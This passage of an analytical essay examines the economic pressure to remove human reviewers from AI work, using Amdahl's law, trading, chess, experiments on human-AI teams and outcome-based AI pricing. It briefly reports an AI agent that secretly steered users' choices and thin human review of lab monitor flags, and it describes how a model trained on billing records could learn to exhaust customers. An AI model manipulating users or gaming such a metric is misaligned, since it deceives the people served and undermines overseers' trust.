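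To apply the rule, a buyer has to know the added risk, which can be hard to establish. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) examines an organisation that releases an AI's answers without review when a checking program gives them a high enough confidence score, and sends the rest to human experts. The test used 1,676 difficult questions about financial documents. With the required score set at 0.90 or 0.95, more than a tenth of the answers released in the first round were wrong. When the limit was set at errors in 5% of released answers, the paper's method approved no release policy in any of 30 repetitions, even with 800 expert evaluations. According to the paper, an organisation may lack the evidence to approve a policy even when the policy's observed error rate is low. A cautious buyer may therefore keep the reviewer for some time after the AI has become good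 enough.

The added risk also depends on how well people review. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to the AI without checking. In their main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. At those rates, a worker who caught every AI error and redid those tasks would succeed 91% of the time, compared with 65% for one who checked nothing. But the worker does the checking, while the employer may bear much of the loss from mistakes, so the worker can have good reason to stop checking when the employer would want the checks to continue. In the model, a small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can also abruptly change the worker's best choice, for instance from checking to not checking.

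A firm can therefore have a human who nominally reviews the AI's work but stops few errors. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites a trial in which people whose AI agent was secretly promoting one option chose that option 86% of the time. A firm applying the break-even rule would tend to drop this kind of review.

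### Delay and Amdahl's law

Review also takes time, so the cost of waiting should be added to the reviewer's wage on the left side of the rule. A day's delay costs nothing if a court filing is due in three weeks, but it can wipe out a trade's whole profit if the share price is about to move.

Amdahl's law, which bears the name of the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the effect of speeding up one part of a process:

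speedup = 1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the original time spent on the part that is sped up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose an AI takes over work that used to fill 90% of the time and does it 100 times faster, while a person's review takes as long as before. With f = 0.9 and s = 100, the whole job is 9.2 times faster. If the job originally took 100 minutes, the AI's part now takes 0.9 minutes and the review still takes 10, which is 92% of the new total.

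Dropping the ten-minute review would have made the job only 1.11 times as fast before the AI arrived, but would now make it 12 times as fast. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen uses this effect to predict that replacing the human will bring larger gains as AI improves. Branwen adds that the gain may justify using an AI that is worse than the person in many respects, if it is better at something crucial like speed or cost.

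The effect is weak where AI speeds up only a small part of the work. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from computer hardware design in which producing a candidate design takes 20% of the time. Making this step 20 times faster makes the whole process only 1.235 times as fast, and the limit is 1.25 even if the step takes no time. The paper also notes that Amdahl's law assumes stages run one after another, whereas in real projects several run at once. A faster design program saves no time if its output would have to wait for a scheduled review anyway. By the same reasoning, a reviewer may cause no delay if the AI works on another part of the project in the meantime.

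Amdahl's law also doesn't show that a buyer can do without the slow step. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to AI-assisted work and treats the novel part of a task, which needs human thought, as the part that more AI agents can't speed up. If a person supplies a judgement that the AI can't yet make well, removing the person removes the delay but also loses the judgement. The paper mentions that a firm could instead use the agents to take on more routine problems in the same time, rather than to finish a fixed amount of work sooner. The firm would then get more from its AI while keeping people in the novel decisions.

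### Trading faster than people can approve

High-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, is Branwen's clearest example of a person taking too long. If a person accounts for half the delay in each decision, even an infinitely fast program can make trading no more than twice as fast. Branwen calls this a crippling disadvantage, since a rival whose program trades without a person doesn't have this limit.

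The essay connects this with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost heavily in 2012 when its software went wrong. Profitable firms can't afford to put many people into such a process, so when something fails, staff may struggle to understand the problem and intervene before losses mount. Speed therefore raises both sides of the break-even rule. Waiting for approval costs more, but so does an error, because a faulty program can make many bad trades before anybody stops it. Firms still trade without approving each order, which suggests they expect waiting to cost them more than errors would.

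Peter McCluskey, on his blog Bayesian Investor, accepts that people are too slow to take part in these trades, but proposes that they contribute earlier, working with AI to do all the learning and make all the strategic decisions before the software runs. While it trades, the software could simply react to patterns in numbers, or aim only to predict the next number correctly. Nothing would lead it to take account of how the numbers relate to the world. A separate process could improve the software between runs. McCluskey expects that these arrangements would usually bring the same benefits as telling an AI to maximise long-term returns.

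Such software is an agent AI with an output-directed objective, so McCluskey accepts step 3 for trading but disputes step 5. His proposal works best where a strategy stays good for some time. If rivals adapt every hour, the firm has to revise its strategy just as often, and people slow down the revisions as they would have slowed down the trades.

McCluskey also objects to Branwen's remark that investors want a machine that keeps producing money. He would not want a roughly human-level AI to choose such a machine, because it probably couldn't tell one that will fail gracefully from one that will collapse like the hedge fund LTCM or Bernie Madoff's investment fraud. He admits that he would probably have chosen a dangerous one when he was less experienced. Buyers act on the losses they expect, so those who underestimate the risk of a rare disaster will switch to an agent too early.

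Early human decisions are useful in chip design, where mistakes are expensive but slow to appear. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes an AI agent that built a specialised processor design in 80 hours, and reports that human review is the major bottleneck. The only remedy its developers had found was for the human designers to think through the main constraints, such as speed and power use, at the start. People divide ordinary programming with AI in a similar way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent and found that the person typically makes most of the decisions about what to do, while the AI makes most of those about how to do it. People who knew more about the subject got more work out of the AI for each instruction.

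McCluskey doubts that this division will stay competitive indefinitely, because supervision takes attention. He imagines starting a pizza company, where he could control every policy with a few hundred employees but would have to delegate many decisions with thousands. As an investor in many companies, he would mostly reward them for expected profit. If the leading AI developers are fairly responsible, he expects services with narrow goals to reach human level a few months to a decade before AI with broad goals.

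### Human-and-computer chess

In chess, human involvement was useful at first but later became harmful. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The next year, Kasparov and Veselin Topalov drew 3–3 in a match in León, Spain, in which each could consult a computer. Kasparov hoped that combining human strategy with a machine's calculation would raise chess to a new level, free of blunders. In 2005 a series of online "freestyle" tournaments began, open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs skilled with chess software won the first one against a field that included grandmasters.

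Branwen describes how the human role then shrank. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players below grandmaster level left most of the play to the computer but still helped a great deal by choosing among its suggestions. From around 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking the wrong move. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings. In a 2017 freestyle tournament, a program finished first and the best human-and-computer team came third. This is only one tournament, and Kasparov still maintained that year that a team with a suitable operator could beat the best machines.

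For about a decade, then, people improved the play of machines that could already compete with the world champion. A reviewer who is weaker than the AI overall can still help if they are better at particular kinds of decision. But once the person causes more errors than they prevent, removing them reduces risk, and an AI that acts is worth more than one that advises whatever the stakes. High stakes then become a reason to remove the person, which is the opposite of the lesson from the court filing.

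Branwen suspects that airliners may be near this point, because human error causes most accidents and it is unclear whether pilots make flights safer overall. But accident records leave out the crashes that pilots prevented, so they can't show whether pilots make flights safer. Chess is also unusually easy for a machine to master, because the rules never change, programs can practise by playing themselves, and everybody agrees on what counts as winning.

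The people in these chess teams were trying to find good moves, but McCluskey thinks people whose main job was to keep an AI pursuing human goals would have a similar problem. He expects they would make enough mistakes in individual decisions to create pressure to hand those decisions to an AI that seemed to share human goals.

### Experiments on AI alone and people using AI

Researchers have compared people, AI and combinations of the two on a wide range of tasks. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers in which people worked with generative AI. AI agents searched for the papers, decided which qualified and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores in standard deviations.

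People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results where experimenters had also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would rank at about the 36th percentile among the better solo performers. Leaving out the most unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

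This average doesn't directly compare a tool with an agent, because the better solo performer was sometimes the person. A breakdown of the same researchers' 2024 analysis, which covered 106 experiments with mostly older kinds of AI, comes closer. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the combination beat the person alone by 0.46 where the person was better than the AI, but trailed the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI was better. In the second case, a buyer who keeps the person pays an extra wage for a worse result on average. This is the best general evidence for step 3, but it applies only to tasks at which AI already outperforms the people who would check it.

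In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when the two divided the work. The AI's lead over people was concentrated in tasks that required a decision, while the two performed more alike when they had to create something. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these patterns as exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways.

Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, and their results varied widely, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. The analysis also excludes papers that have not yet passed peer review, so many of the experiments must have used models weaker than those of late 2026. This probably makes human help look more valuable than it now is on tasks where AI has since improved. But the experiments can also understate the value of keeping a reviewer, because most compare average performance, whereas the break-even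 rule depends on serious errors. A lawyer could make the typical filing slightly worse and still stop the one in fifty that would lose the case, and an experiment with a hundred participants would barely show the benefit.

### When a rival drops the human step

The break-even rule treats each buyer separately, but the cost of waiting often depends on what competitors do. In another invented case, two delivery firms use AI to quote prices for the same jobs. Each firm pays an employee $5 to check a quote, which prevents a 2% chance of a $500 pricing mistake. The check saves $10 on average, so both firms keep it. Then one firm discovers that answering instantly wins it one extra job for every five quotes. Each job brings $40 in profit, so answering instantly is worth $8 a quote. If the firm drops the check, it saves $5 and earns $8 but loses an average of $10 to mistakes, which leaves it $3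 ahead on each quote.

The other firm keeps losing those jobs until it drops the check too. Then neither firm is faster, and each is $5 a quote worse off than when both checked. Neither can bring the check back alone without losing jobs. Competition can therefore remove a human step that both firms would rather keep, although this depends on customers rewarding speed. If customers could see which firm checked its quotes and cared more about mistakes than speed, the slower firm might win the jobs.

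Pistillo and colleagues argue that the leading AI companies face this kind of pressure in their own research. As the companies automate more steps, the steps people still do take up a larger share of the remaining time, so each further step they hand to AI brings a larger speed-up than the last. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's statement that sessions with its model Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. By Amdahl's law, removing all that waiting would make a session five times faster. Research as a whole would probably speed up by less, because an employee can keep several sessions open and leave some waiting.

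At these companies, people already review very little of what AI agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI activity each week, and employees read about 50 of them. Senior staff still make the most consequential decisions about whether projects go ahead. The break-even rule would predict this division. Checking every routine action would take an enormous amount of time, and few of those actions matter much, whereas decisions like whether to release a model are rare and a mistake could do serious harm. Pistillo and colleagues expect the companies to start handing these decisions to AI too. They cite the companies' expectation that once AI helps to build its successors, an early advantage could grow into a lasting lead. A company that believes this may consider a week's delay worse than most of the mistakes a reviewer could prevent.

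## Paying by result, from lawyers' fees to AI agents

If buyers want outcomes, they should like paying by result. This kind of pricing is much older than software, and the professions that sell expert help have variously adopted, restricted and banned it. Most still charge for time or services.

### Lawyers, doctors and fund managers

In the United States, someone hurt in a car accident can usually hire a lawyer without paying anything in advance. Under a contingency fee, the lawyer takes a share of the money recovered, often about a third, and gets nothing if the claim fails. This suits injury cases because the result is a sum of money and many injured people couldn't pay by the hour. Other legal work is harder to price this way. A company that wants a contract drafted may not learn for years whether it was a good one, and a company defending a lawsuit has no winnings to share. These clients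 mostly pay an hourly rate or a fixed fee, though they want a good result as much as the injured person does.

A contingency fee also gives the lawyer only part of the client's incentive. Suppose another $4,000 worth of the lawyer's time would add $9,000 to a settlement. With a one-third fee, the lawyer would receive only $3,000 of that, and so has a reason to settle early even though the extra work is worth more than it costs.

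The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states follow in some form, forbid contingency fees for defending criminal cases. They also forbid fees that depend on obtaining a divorce or on the amount of alimony or property settlement, though a lawyer may take a share for collecting overdue support. One common justification is that the lawyer's reward could conflict with the client's interests. A lawyer paid only for an acquittal would lose the fee by recommending a plea bargain, even one that spared the client years in prison, and a lawyer paid only for a divorce would lose it if the couple reconciled.

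Patients go to doctors to get better, but doctors charge for the consultation or the operation, or draw a salary. The American Medical Association has long considered it unethical to make a doctor's fee depend on successful treatment, since this implies that the doctor can guarantee success. Recovery also depends on the illness and on what patients do at home. A surgeon paid only for cures would have an incentive to avoid the sickest patients.

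Hedge funds, which invest mainly for institutions and wealthy people, traditionally charge 2% of assets a year plus 20% of profits. Profit is easier to measure than health, but this fee can still reward the wrong decision. If a manager takes a bet with an even chance of gaining or losing $30 million, the investors gain nothing on average before fees. The manager collects $6 million after a win and pays nothing back after a loss, so the manager makes $3 million on average. Many funds therefore require managers to make up past losses before taking another share of profits. US law generally stops investment advisers from charging ordinary clients a share of their gains, but allows it for wealthy ones.

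Surgeons, trial lawyers and fund managers act for their clients as well as advising them, often without being paid by result. A consultant, by contrast, may take a share of the savings from advice that the client's own staff carry out. It is therefore hard to infer from how an expert is paid whether the expert or the client carries out the work.

### Luck and work that nobody can measure

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why payment by result has limits in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), where "agent" means anyone who works on another's behalf. A fee that depends on results encourages effort, but it also makes the seller's income depend on luck. In the simplest version of their model, the best contract combines a fixed fee with a share β of the measured result:

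β = 1/(1 + r·c·σ²)

Here r is how much the seller dislikes risk, c is how steeply the cost of effort rises, and σ² is the variance in the result due to luck. Raising β, the seller's share, increases effort in proportion, but the burden of risk on the seller grows with the square of β, so beyond some point the added risk outweighs the gain from extra effort. If luck plays no part, β is 1 and the seller keeps every extra dollar the work produces. If r·c·σ² equals 4, the best share falls to a fifth.

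The seller's risk also depends on the number of jobs. An unfriendly jury can ruin a lawyer with one enormous case, but a company whose software answers a million small questions loses little from bad luck on any one of them. Sellers should therefore be most willing to accept payment by result for small jobs that they do very often.

Holmström and Milgrom's better-known argument is about jobs in which only some parts can be measured. If a teacher's pay depends on pupils' test scores, the teacher has reason to spend more time on what the test covers and less on encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. When a worker can easily move effort from one part of a job to another, and the unmeasured part is important, a fixed salary may work better than any bonus. This can be true even if test scores are accurate and cheap to collect.

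Under the theory, buyers can care intensely about an outcome and still prefer not to pay for it directly. The theory also suggests that AI is most likely to be sold by result when the work is frequent and inexpensive and has an end that both sides can observe.

### How a conversation becomes a charge

Customer service fits that description. Suppose a customer receives a broken lamp and opens a chat with the online shop that sold it. The shop uses Fin, an AI agent from the software company Intercom. Intercom charges the shop $0.99 if Fin resolves the conversation, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*.

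A conversation counts as resolved only if Fin gives an actual answer, not just a greeting or a clarifying question that the customer ignores. If the customer then writes "OK thanks", Intercom calls it a confirmed resolution. If the customer simply leaves, Intercom calls it an assumed resolution, and the shop pays the same price. This includes customers who leave in annoyance, unless Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person. If the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom removes the charge, even in a later billing period.

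Zendesk, which also sells customer-service software, waits until a customer has gone 72 hours without following up, then has a language model read the conversation and judge whether the AI solved the problem. Under rules it introduced in May 2026, Zendesk charges only for conversations that pass this check. It records those that fail as "contained resolutions".

HubSpot, which makes sales and marketing software, also waits 72 hours, but its test is simpler. According to HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent*, the AI must have shared a source, such as a help article, or performed an action, such as resetting a password, and the visitor must not have asked for a person within those 72 hours. Later complaints don't change the result.

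Salesforce, the largest of these companies, began charging per resolution for its Help Agent in June 2026. Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* reports the rules as Prasad Raje, a Salesforce product executive, explained them. The user and the AI must exchange at least two turns of messages, and the user's last feedback must not be explicitly negative. If the user then says nothing for two hours in a chat, or ten minutes on the phone, Salesforce counts the matter as resolved. Martin asked whether this includes someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor. Raje replied that Salesforce can't see why a customer closes a tab or what they do next.

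In all four cases the seller writes the definition and its own software applies it, which has caused arguments. When Zendesk announced the first version of its system in 2024, one customer complained on the forum page *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* that an unchanged, years-old bot now showed about 1,300 resolutions a month, many of them false. The customer's plan included 210, and it expected to pay over $10,000 more a year. It wanted Zendesk to count a resolution only if the person using the bot clicked to confirm it.

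The consulting firm BCG describes a customer-service vendor that had similar disagreements and set up an arbitration process. Salesforce offers customers who dispute a charge a report with full transcripts. The transcripts can show whether Salesforce followed its rule, but not whether the person in the conversation got what they needed.

### When a person takes over

All of these sellers usually waive the fee if the customer asks for a human. Zendesk does so even if its AI has already checked the customer's identity and gathered the details, and Salesforce does so even if its AI has done "many valuable activities". An article on the news site Salesforce Ben raises the question of what should happen when an agent completes 90% of a task before passing it on. Under these rules, the seller normally charges nothing for that work.

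The exceptions depend on who starts the handover. If Fin has answered and the customer hasn't asked for more help, Intercom still charges when an employee steps in. HubSpot likewise ignores handovers that the business itself arranges. The measured result can also be a well-prepared handover. Intercom charges $0.99 when Fin completes a procedure that the business designed to end with a person, such as collecting details of a damaged item before an employee decides on the refund.

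HubSpot's pricing rules distinguish even more clearly between a tool and an agent. The same AI can draft replies for a company's staff to send, edit or discard. These drafts use none of the credits that HubSpot sells. When the AI sends its own replies and resolves the conversation, HubSpot charges $0.50. This difference is weaker evidence than it seems for step 3, the claim that an AI which also acts is worth more, because HubSpot requires a paid subscription for either use, so the drafts help to sell the subscription. Other companies do charge for AI that assists staff. Salesforce's *Agentforce Pricing* lists add-ons at $125 per user a month, which would pay for about 62 Help Agent resolutions.

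Zendesk has since introduced a plan that charges by result whether or not the AI works alone. *Zendesk CEO says AI is already doing up to 90% of its customer service* (Tutova, 2026) describes the plan, Zendesk Unlimited, which was still in early access in November. It has no fee per user and charges from $0.99 for each customer issue resolved "whether by AI, a human, or both". Zendesk earns this fee even if the buyer's own employee handles the whole conversation. The buyer still saves that employee's time by letting the AI finish alone, so the pressure to remove the person comes from the wage, as in the break-even rule, rather than from how Zendesk charges.

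### Comparing the prices

Sierra, which builds customer-service agents for large brands, publishes no prices. Its *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* explains that it agrees with each client on what counts as a paid result, which may be a resolved conversation, a customer talked out of cancelling, or an additional sale. Sierra charges by conversation for some work, such as greeting customers and sending them to the right department.

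The last column of this table applies the list prices to an invented month with 1,000 conversations. The AI resolves 600 of them under each company's definition. In the other 400, the customer asks for a person, and the buyer's staff solve the problem.

| Plan | Price per result | If the customer goes silent after an answer | If the customer asks for a person | Charge for the invented month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
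| HubSpot customer agent | $0.50 | Charge after 72 hours | No charge | $300 |
| Intercom Fin | $0.99 | Charge | Usually no charge | $594 |
| Zendesk AI agents | $1.50 in advance, $2 as used | Charge after 72 hours if the AI check is passed | No charge | $900 or $1,200 |
| Zendesk Unlimited | From $0.99 | Depends on Zendesk's evaluation | Charge if the issue is resolved | From $990 |
| Salesforce Help Agent | $2 | Charge after 2 hours (10 minutes by phone) | No charge unless the last feedback is positive | $1,200 |
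| Sierra | Not published | Depends on the contract | Usually no charge | Not published |

These charges exclude subscription fees and any resolutions that subscriptions include. They vary fourfold, which suggests that a resolution has no settled market price. In April 2026, HubSpot switched from charging $1 for every conversation to charging $0.50 for each one its agent resolves. The company reports that the agent resolves 65% of conversations, so 1,000 conversations that used to cost $1,000 would now cost $325.

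Buyers can pay a lot to avoid the risk of failure. Salesforce also sells its AI by the action, at $0.10 each. Its price list includes the example of a customer asking where an order is, which takes two actions, so a thousand such conversations would cost $200. If the Help Agent resolved 600 of them, at $2 per resolution, the bill would be $1,200. Paying by result would be cheaper only if the AI resolved fewer than one conversation in ten. The comparison understates the relative cost of paying by the action, because the Help Agent's fee also covers database queries that Salesforce otherwise meters separately, and harder problems need more actions. But it fits Holmström and Milgrom's point that a seller will want compensation for taking on the buyer's risk.

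Some sellers accept that risk before they know they can make money. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that Intercom set its price at $0.99 per resolution although it expected each one to cost $1.21. Its chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, said the company lost money on each resolution at first but later reached the profit margins usual for software.

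OpenAI, a leading AI developer, has begun to offer similar terms. According to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*, in 2026 it began giving some major customers the option of paying only when its AI completes tasks such as handling support conversations. Intercom and Zendesk already price this kind of work by result.

### How many sellers offer it and how many buyers want it

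Most companies that build AI products still don't charge by outcome. Rike and Buchanan cite a 2026 survey by the investment firm ICONIQ in which 23% did, up from 18% six months earlier.

Buyers are also less keen on paying by outcome than the demand argument might suggest. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Are Outcome-Based and Hybrid AI Pricing Models Rewriting the Vendor Playbook?*, reports a survey by the research firm Futurum, run in the first half of the year, of people who choose business software. When asked how they preferred to pay, 43% chose paying by use, 27% chose paying by outcome, and fewer than one in five chose the traditional fee per user. Paying by use means paying for failed attempts as well, so many buyers who presumably want outcomes still prefer not to tie payment to them.

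A survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which BCG cites, helps explain why. Among buyers, 47% struggled to define clear, measurable outcomes and 36% worried about predicting their costs. A quarter had trouble agreeing with vendors on how much of the value came from the product, and 24% said that outcomes often depended on things the vendor didn't control. The last complaint is about luck, in Holmström and Milgrom's terms, and the most common one is about measurement. Buyers can have both complaints and still care about outcomes.

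Buyers worry about cost even though the bill rises only when the AI succeeds, because a finance department has to approve a budget before it knows how many customers will write in. Raje argues that Salesforce's single price makes budgeting easier, because a buyer usually knows how many conversations to expect and can estimate the share that the AI will resolve. Buyers can also set limits. Intercom lets them cap the number of resolutions, and Zendesk says that customers of Zendesk Unlimited choose an "Outcome Budget".

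BCG found that customers pay more readily for a complete task, such as resolving a support request, than for isolated steps like identifying the issue. This supports step 3. But customers also valued expertise, including specialised insights and proprietary data, which a tool can supply. Of the IT buyers BCG surveyed, 91% were interested only in partly autonomous agents. These answers appear to date from 2025, when agents were much less capable, so the 91% may have fallen since. They at least show that a buyer can want a whole job done and still want a person involved.

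BCG also distinguishes paying for completed jobs from paying for financial results, such as higher revenue or lower costs. It calls paying for financial results the ideal form of pricing by value but the hardest to put into practice. Its example is an AI that persuades customers to renew their subscriptions. Even an excellent one can't guarantee renewals, because customers' decisions also depend on the economy and the product's quality. BCG also lists paying for completed jobs among the least popular methods, mainly because buyers and sellers struggle to agree on what counts as completion, but expects it to become common.

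### Salesforce goes back to charging per user

Salesforce has tried almost every pricing method. It launched Agentforce, its platform for AI agents, in late 2024 at $2 per conversation, whatever the result. According to the trade site SaaStr, even large customers called this price unpredictable, and only 3,000 of the 5,000 deals in the first two quarters were paid. In May 2025 Salesforce added a price per action. In its announcement, Salesforce (2025) quoted Sheryl Kingstone, an analyst at 451 Research, who said that most businesses still preferred to buy technology through licences, although more of them wanted prices related to outcomes.

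Late in 2025, Salesforce returned to charging per user. TechRadar's *Salesforce says per-user pricing will be new AI norm* attributes the change to customers' demand for predictable bills. Forrester's *AI Agents Become Economic Actors* describes an agreement that gives a customer unlimited use of Agentforce for a fixed fee over two or three years, and reports that Salesforce was willing to lose money on some AI deals. In June 2026, the company added the price per resolution. It still sells all of these plans.

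This return to licences is evidence that buyers don't always want to pay for outcomes, but not that they don't want agents, because the customers kept the AI and changed only how they paid for it. Under a fixed fee for unlimited use, each additional task costs the buyer nothing, so the buyer has more reason to let the AI act, as long as mistakes do little damage. The seller has less reason to encourage this, because each task uses computing power but brings in no extra money until the contract comes up for renewal.

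### What a fee per resolution rewards

A seller who charges per resolution earns more when its AI resolves more conversations alone. In the invented month, Intercom would collect another $99 if Fin resolved 700 conversations instead of 600. A seller who charges for each human user has the opposite incentive, as Sierra points out in criticizing older customer-service companies. The better their AI becomes, the fewer employees their clients need, and the fewer licences they can sell. Sierra has a commercial interest in this comparison, but the arithmetic is right. Pricing by result therefore strengthens step 4, because it directly rewards sellers for removing the person. It is also one way to earn money from the service budgets that Bek urged founders to pursue.

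The effect on step 3 is much smaller. If an AI gives a wrong answer and the customer asks for a person, the shop doesn't owe Intercom the 99 cents. But if the AI mistakenly promises a $500 refund, waiving the fee covers almost none of the loss. Under any of these plans, the buyer bears the cost of a serious error unless the contract or the law makes the seller pay for it.

A resolution is also much closer to an output than to an outcome. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* gives the hypothetical example of a furniture shop that pays an AI vendor $2 per resolution. One shopper gives up and buys from a competitor, and a loyal customer decides that returning an item isn't worth the trouble. Both stop replying, their conversations pass the automated check, and the shop pays for both. Zendesk's check can catch some such failures, because a transcript may show that the AI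 never answered the question. But a transcript can't show whether a customer who got a reasonable answer will shop there again.

Intercom and HubSpot charge some fees whether or not the client makes a sale. If an online shopper asks for running shoes under $100 and Fin suggests some, Intercom charges the shop $0.99 even if the shopper only looks at them. For sales work, it charges $9.99 when Fin finds that a prospect meets the client's criteria and sends them to a sales call, a free trial or a sign-up page. HubSpot charges $1 for each lead that its AI recommends contacting. Sierra's fee for preventing a cancellation is more closely tied to the client's profit, though the customer can still leave the next month.

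A company paid for each query its AI resolves faces an incentive problem like that of Holmström and Milgrom's teacher. It can raise its resolution rate by improving the AI's answers or by making it harder to reach a person. It earns the same fee either way, but the client bears the loss if customers leave. In a Zendesk survey cited by Tutova, 84% of consumers wanted a human option to remain available. Intercom and Salesforce limit the problem by waiving the fee when someone asks for a person, but this also gives the seller a reason to discourage people from asking.

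The fee doesn't determine what the AI aims at. A company can charge per resolution and train its model only to give accurate answers, which is an output-directed objective. If it instead trained the model on the billing record, the model would learn to bring about 72 hours of silence from the customer. That is a world-directed objective, and wearing customers out would satisfy it just as well as helping them would. It is still narrow and ends after three days, unlike the money machine on Branwen's list of things people want.

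A results-based fee for something like that machine would have to depend on a client's profit over many years, which is the kind of result that is hardest to put in a contract. The Pricing Conundrum predicts that as AI agents take on broader and less clearly defined work, payment by result will shrink from the whole price to one part of it. Companies might still buy agents with open-ended aims, but they would probably pay for them mainly by the month or by use.

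## Products that people buy for their output

The most direct counterexamples to the demand argument are products that people seem to buy for their output. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith lists translating languages, classifying proteins and predicting human responses as tasks that don't seem to require planning or strategic awareness, "at least at current levels of performance." He drew heavily on an unpublished document by Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher. Carlsmith adds that most of the work in powerful fields like science and engineering might not require these abilities either. The AI systems of 2021 mostly lacked them, which he thought might be a clue to the future economy, although this partly reflected what developers could build at the time.

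These claims are about what a task requires, but the demand argument depends on whether a buyer who has the output would also pay to have the next step done. A translation program with no goals can still be worth more to a publisher once somebody connects it to a program that lays out and prints the book.

### Translations, proteins and predictions

Someone who translates a foreign newspaper article to read it has no further work to hand over to an AI. A manufacturer that translates a manual still has to lay it out, check the safety warnings and send it to a printer, and might pay an AI to do all of that. Both kinds of customer are common. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a series on how people use its model Claude, Anthropic (2026) found that 42% of conversations producing a translation were for work and 44% were personal. It also rated how many decisions each conversation left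 to Claude, and translations were among the lowest-rated outputs because the original text largely determines the answer. Some products now have translation built in, such as web browsers that translate a page as it opens, so the user gets a text to read without having to ask for it.

Biologists rarely want to know about a protein for its own sake. The best-known AI system in this area, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape, a task close to Carlsmith's example. In 2022, DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute put predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins into a free database. Researchers can look up a shape there without running any AI, so they use only the output. But a drug company wants a medicine, and the shape is an early stage on the way to one. Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of DeepMind that uses this technology to design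 drugs, signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis in January 2024. The two drug companies paid $82.5 million in advance and promised up to about $2.9 billion more if the projects reach agreed milestones, so nearly all the possible money depends on later results. Predicting a shape remains separate from producing a medicine because the laboratory work and clinical trials in between are slow and regulators require them, but buyers would gladly have those steps automated too.

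Companies have gone furthest in automating action on predictions of how people will respond. A film studio's staff can ignore a forecast of how audiences might react to an ending. In online advertising, however, a program estimates how likely a user is to click on each of many advertisements, combines these estimates with the advertisers' bids, and displays the winner before the page has finished loading, without anyone reviewing the choice. Companies automated this step long before chatbots existed. In a 2025 interview with the newsletter *Stratechery*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described a further step in which a business would state its objective, connect its bank account and leave the pictures, the targeting and the measurement to Meta.

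Carlsmith's examples therefore give mixed support to the idea of lasting demand for outputs. People who buy translation often need only the translated text. Protein prediction remains a separate product because the next steps are hard to automate, while click prediction has become part of a larger system that acts. Even there, the click predictor can have an output-directed objective, since its developers can train it solely to make accurate estimates.

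### Demand for systems like GPT and DALL-E

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) imagines a future where demand is mostly for tools like OpenAI's text model GPT and its image generator DALL-E. These systems transform an input in a known way and don't try to bring anything about in the world. In this scenario, companies that set out to build AI without goals have no trouble doing so, and ethical and safety concerns have reduced the desire for anything else. A few systems are at least as agentic as people, but they make up a small part of the economy.

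Grace presented this as something that might happen if the pressure toward goal-directed AI is real but too weak to cause a disaster, and did not predict that it would. According to the essay, the pressure exists because an agent automates high-level planning for its buyer. A system without goals might do almost the same mental work, but a person would still have to look at the objective, decide what would achieve it and ask the system for that.

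By this account, an agent adds little when the buyer already knows what to ask for. Someone who uses an image generator to make a picture of their dog dressed as an admiral can describe it in a sentence, and is finished when the picture looks right. A shop could use the same generator to attract more customers, but it doesn't know which picture would do that, so it might also pay for a system that makes fifty, shows them to different visitors and keeps the ones that lead to sales.

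Image generation has held up well as a product of the kind Grace describes. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects and found that the few successes were mainly creative work, such as logos, advertisements and sound effects for a video game. Jobs like these are finished when the client has the file.

People use text models both as tools that produce outputs and as agents. According to Anthropic, most people used Claude by conversing with it in mid-2025. A year later, sessions increasingly consisted of long tasks in Claude Code, its programming agent, and Cowork, its agent for office work. The company sells the same models in all these products, so a model that rewrites a paragraph for one customer may work for hours on another's computer. Many people are content to use a general model as a tool, but their demand for outputs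 doesn't sustain a market for a separate, safer kind of model.

### Route finders and driverless taxis

In his letters with Tallinn, Karnofsky doubted that any reasonable person would be tempted to connect Google Maps to a car. Fifteen years later, people still use route finders for directions, but engineers have also built that connection, so the tool has become a component of an agent. As Carlsmith understood them in 2021, self-driving cars combine long-range planning like that of Google Maps with short-term predictions of what others on the road will do.

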